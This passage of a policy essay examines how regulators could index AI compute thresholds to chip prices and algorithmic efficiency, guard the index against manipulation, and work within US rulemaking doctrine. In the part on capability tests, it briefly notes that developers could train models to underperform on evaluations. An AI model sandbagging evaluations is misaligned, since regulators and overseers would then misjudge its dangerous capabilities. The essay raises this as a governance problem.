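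In the base year, developers spend $344 million on 2.15 × 10^26 operations, or $1.60 per 10^18 operations. The next year, they spend $388 million on 2.69 × 10^26 operations, so the price falls 10% to $1.44. If consumer prices rise by 3%, the threshold rises from 10^26 to 10^26 × 1.03 / 0.90, or about 1.15 × 10^26 operations. Crossing it costs $165 million, compared with $160 million in the base year.

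Statisticians usually avoid this kind of average, but it works here because the law treats all operations alike. It also partly addresses the number-format problem. If developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit training, they perform more operations for the same money, so p falls and the threshold rises to match. But a developer that stays with 16-bit training can then perform somewhat more operations before reaching the threshold.

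The base date matters more here than it does for mergers. If the agency chose a year in which a shortage had pushed rents 20% above their trend, p_0 would be 20% too high. Once rents returned to trend, the threshold would be 20% too high for as long as the law used that base. Averaging rents over two years reduces the risk.

The limit on yearly change must be higher than the long-run trend, or the line would fall further behind each year. At the middle rates, the line rises by 34% a year, so a limit of 50% leaves some room. If prices halved in one year, the line would need to double, so it would rise by 50% at first and by a further third the next year. This limit would not suit a capability line, which has to fall by two thirds in a single year at the middle rate.

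Merger law fixes a deal's status on the day it closes. For training, the first day of the main run is a better choice, because a run takes months and a developer needs to know its duties before starting. A developer might postpone a run from December to January to benefit from a higher threshold, but with yearly updates it could do this only once a year. The two-year limit prevents a company from training new versions of an old model indefinitely under an old threshold.

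### Runs close to the line

A run of 9.9 × 10^25 operations is no safer than one of 10.1 × 10^25, and a developer's forecast can easily be wrong by more than that difference. Such errors would matter less if developers notified the agency and kept records once they expected to exceed 80% of the threshold, with the full duties starting at the threshold itself. A developer that planned 9 × 10^25 operations and ended up with 1.05 × 10^26 would then already be in contact with the agency. The records would also help the agency spot companies that divide a project into several runs to stay below the threshold.

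To handle uncertainty in the index, the agency could publish a range with each estimate and move the line only as far as the whole range supports. Suppose the capability line is 10^26 operations, and better methods make each operation two to six times as effective after a year. The new line should then be somewhere between 1.7 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. Every estimate in the range supports a cut to 5 × 10^25 or lower, so the agency could cut the line to 5 × 10^25 at once. If the gain turned out to be more than twofold, some capable models would escape the law until the next review.

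Setting the threshold below the level where serious risks begin would leave a buffer for improvements made after the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques can add as much capability as 5 to 30 times more training compute. If serious risks begin at 10^26 operations, a threshold of 2 × 10^25 allows for the low end of that range. It would also cover many harmless models, so it should trigger only light duties.

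The European Union's rebuttable presumption allows for correcting the status of models that the threshold wrongly captures, but a developer can rebut it only after training. Heim and Koessler would let regulators require precautions on the basis of compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes a template for such rebuttals in drug regulation, where a manufacturer of generic drugs gets a less rigorous review by showing that its product is similar to an approved one. An AI developer could likewise compare its model with one the regulator has already examined.

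*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that companies increasingly improve their models by having them reason for longer when they answer, which adds nothing to the training total. An operations threshold can therefore miss such models, but a capability test would cover them. The capability test would work best as an alternative to the operations test, so that meeting either test could bring a model under the law. A revenue test is better suited to deciding how heavy a developer's duties should be.

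### Manipulation

Both sellers and developers could gain from a low measured price, because it raises the operations line and exempts more runs. List prices are the easiest to manipulate. If a provider with a 30% weight in an index of list prices halves its price while its chips are sold out, the index falls by 15% and the line rises by 18%, although no customer pays less. If the index uses contract prices instead, the provider has to give real customers the discount to lower the index. Halving a price of $2.40 on 30 million chip-hours would cost it $36 million.

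A seller could still write a low rent into the contract and recover the money through charges for storage or support. Sellers should therefore report everything the customer pays, including prepayments and shares in the customer's company. The agency should leave out sales between related companies, such as a cloud company and its own AI laboratory. The 25% cap on weights limits the effect of any remaining manipulation.

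Stating the threshold in operations removes most of the benefit of a dishonest cost estimate. Under SB 1047, a developer that understated a cost of $120 million by 20% would have reported $96 million and escaped the law. Under the specification above, each developer's status depends on its count of operations. If the agency included owned clusters in the index, a developer with a 10% weight that understated its costs by 20% would lower the index by 2% and raise the threshold by about the same amount.

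A developer could still undercount its operations, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. The agency would need the power to check the developer's report against the chip-hours on its cloud bills. With a frontier-relative threshold, the company with the largest run could also raise the threshold for everyone by exaggerating its total.

### Automatic indexing and agency review

The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that an agency should be able to update the definition, and cites the MTOPS limits as a cautionary example. In its 2025 comments to California's policy working group, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the institute described numerical thresholds as particularly likely to become obsolete.

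Ordinary American rulemaking would be too slow for a yearly update. An agency has to publish a proposal, take comments, respond to them and usually wait 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. This can take several months to several years, and White House review of the most significant rules typically adds several months. At the middle rate, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls ninefold in two years.

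Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on exports of AI chips to China. Congress can also let an agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards.

The courts impose a different kind of limit. Until the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, they had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The institute gives the example of "small electric motors", for which Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards. In 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and upheld the department's definition. Today a court would decide for itself which reading was better, so an agency that changed a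 compute threshold without explicit authority would risk having a court reject its interpretation of the law.

Two other doctrines limit how much power Congress can hand over. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, but it may become stricter. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation to decide matters of great economic or political significance, and the institute thinks that defining frontier AI could be one of them. (These doctrines apply to federal agencies, and states have their own rules.)

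A formula in the statute avoids most of these problems, because Congress has already made the decision. The FTC, for example, changes its merger thresholds with a two-page notice. But a formula works only as long as it measures the right thing. If Congress authorises an agency to update only the number of operations, the agency may be unable to switch to another measure when operations stop tracking capability. A very broad power, however, would let officials decide, with little guidance, which models to regulate. Congress could allow the agency to change the unit provided it publishes both the old and the new measure for a year and explains how it converted the limit.

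In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed a definition based on capability instead. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to write the definition in consultation with industry and set up a process for regular updates. Nobody would have to estimate algorithmic efficiency to keep the definition current. It would also cover models that developers make cheaply by distilling larger ones.

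If a capability definition were the only test, however, developers would be unsure of their duties until they had trained the model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that there is no standard way to evaluate capabilities, that tests can show a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove it lacks one, and that developers could train models to underperform. Officials have to consult industry, which has most of the expertise, but the export limits show the risk of relying on companies' forecasts. The federal centre's definition would be more useful as a second test, after an operations threshold that lets developers know in advance when they need to prepare.

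The choice between a formula and a review should depend on how well the quantity can be measured. Revenue thresholds can follow GNP or consumer prices automatically. A threshold can also follow the price of compute automatically once the price index has run for a few years without large revisions. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ too much for a formula, so a capability threshold needs a yearly decision by an agency that must publish its reasons.

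Separate bodies should calculate the index and set the threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is the natural choice for the price index because it already collects confidential prices from companies and has tested quality adjustment on cloud computing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could estimate algorithmic efficiency and maintain the capability test. The agency that enforces the law would then set the capability line, within limits set by Congress.

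A fixed timetable would make delay less likely. In a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. Congress could also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline. For a threshold meant to track capability, the default could be to lower it by the smallest amount that the published range of estimates supports.
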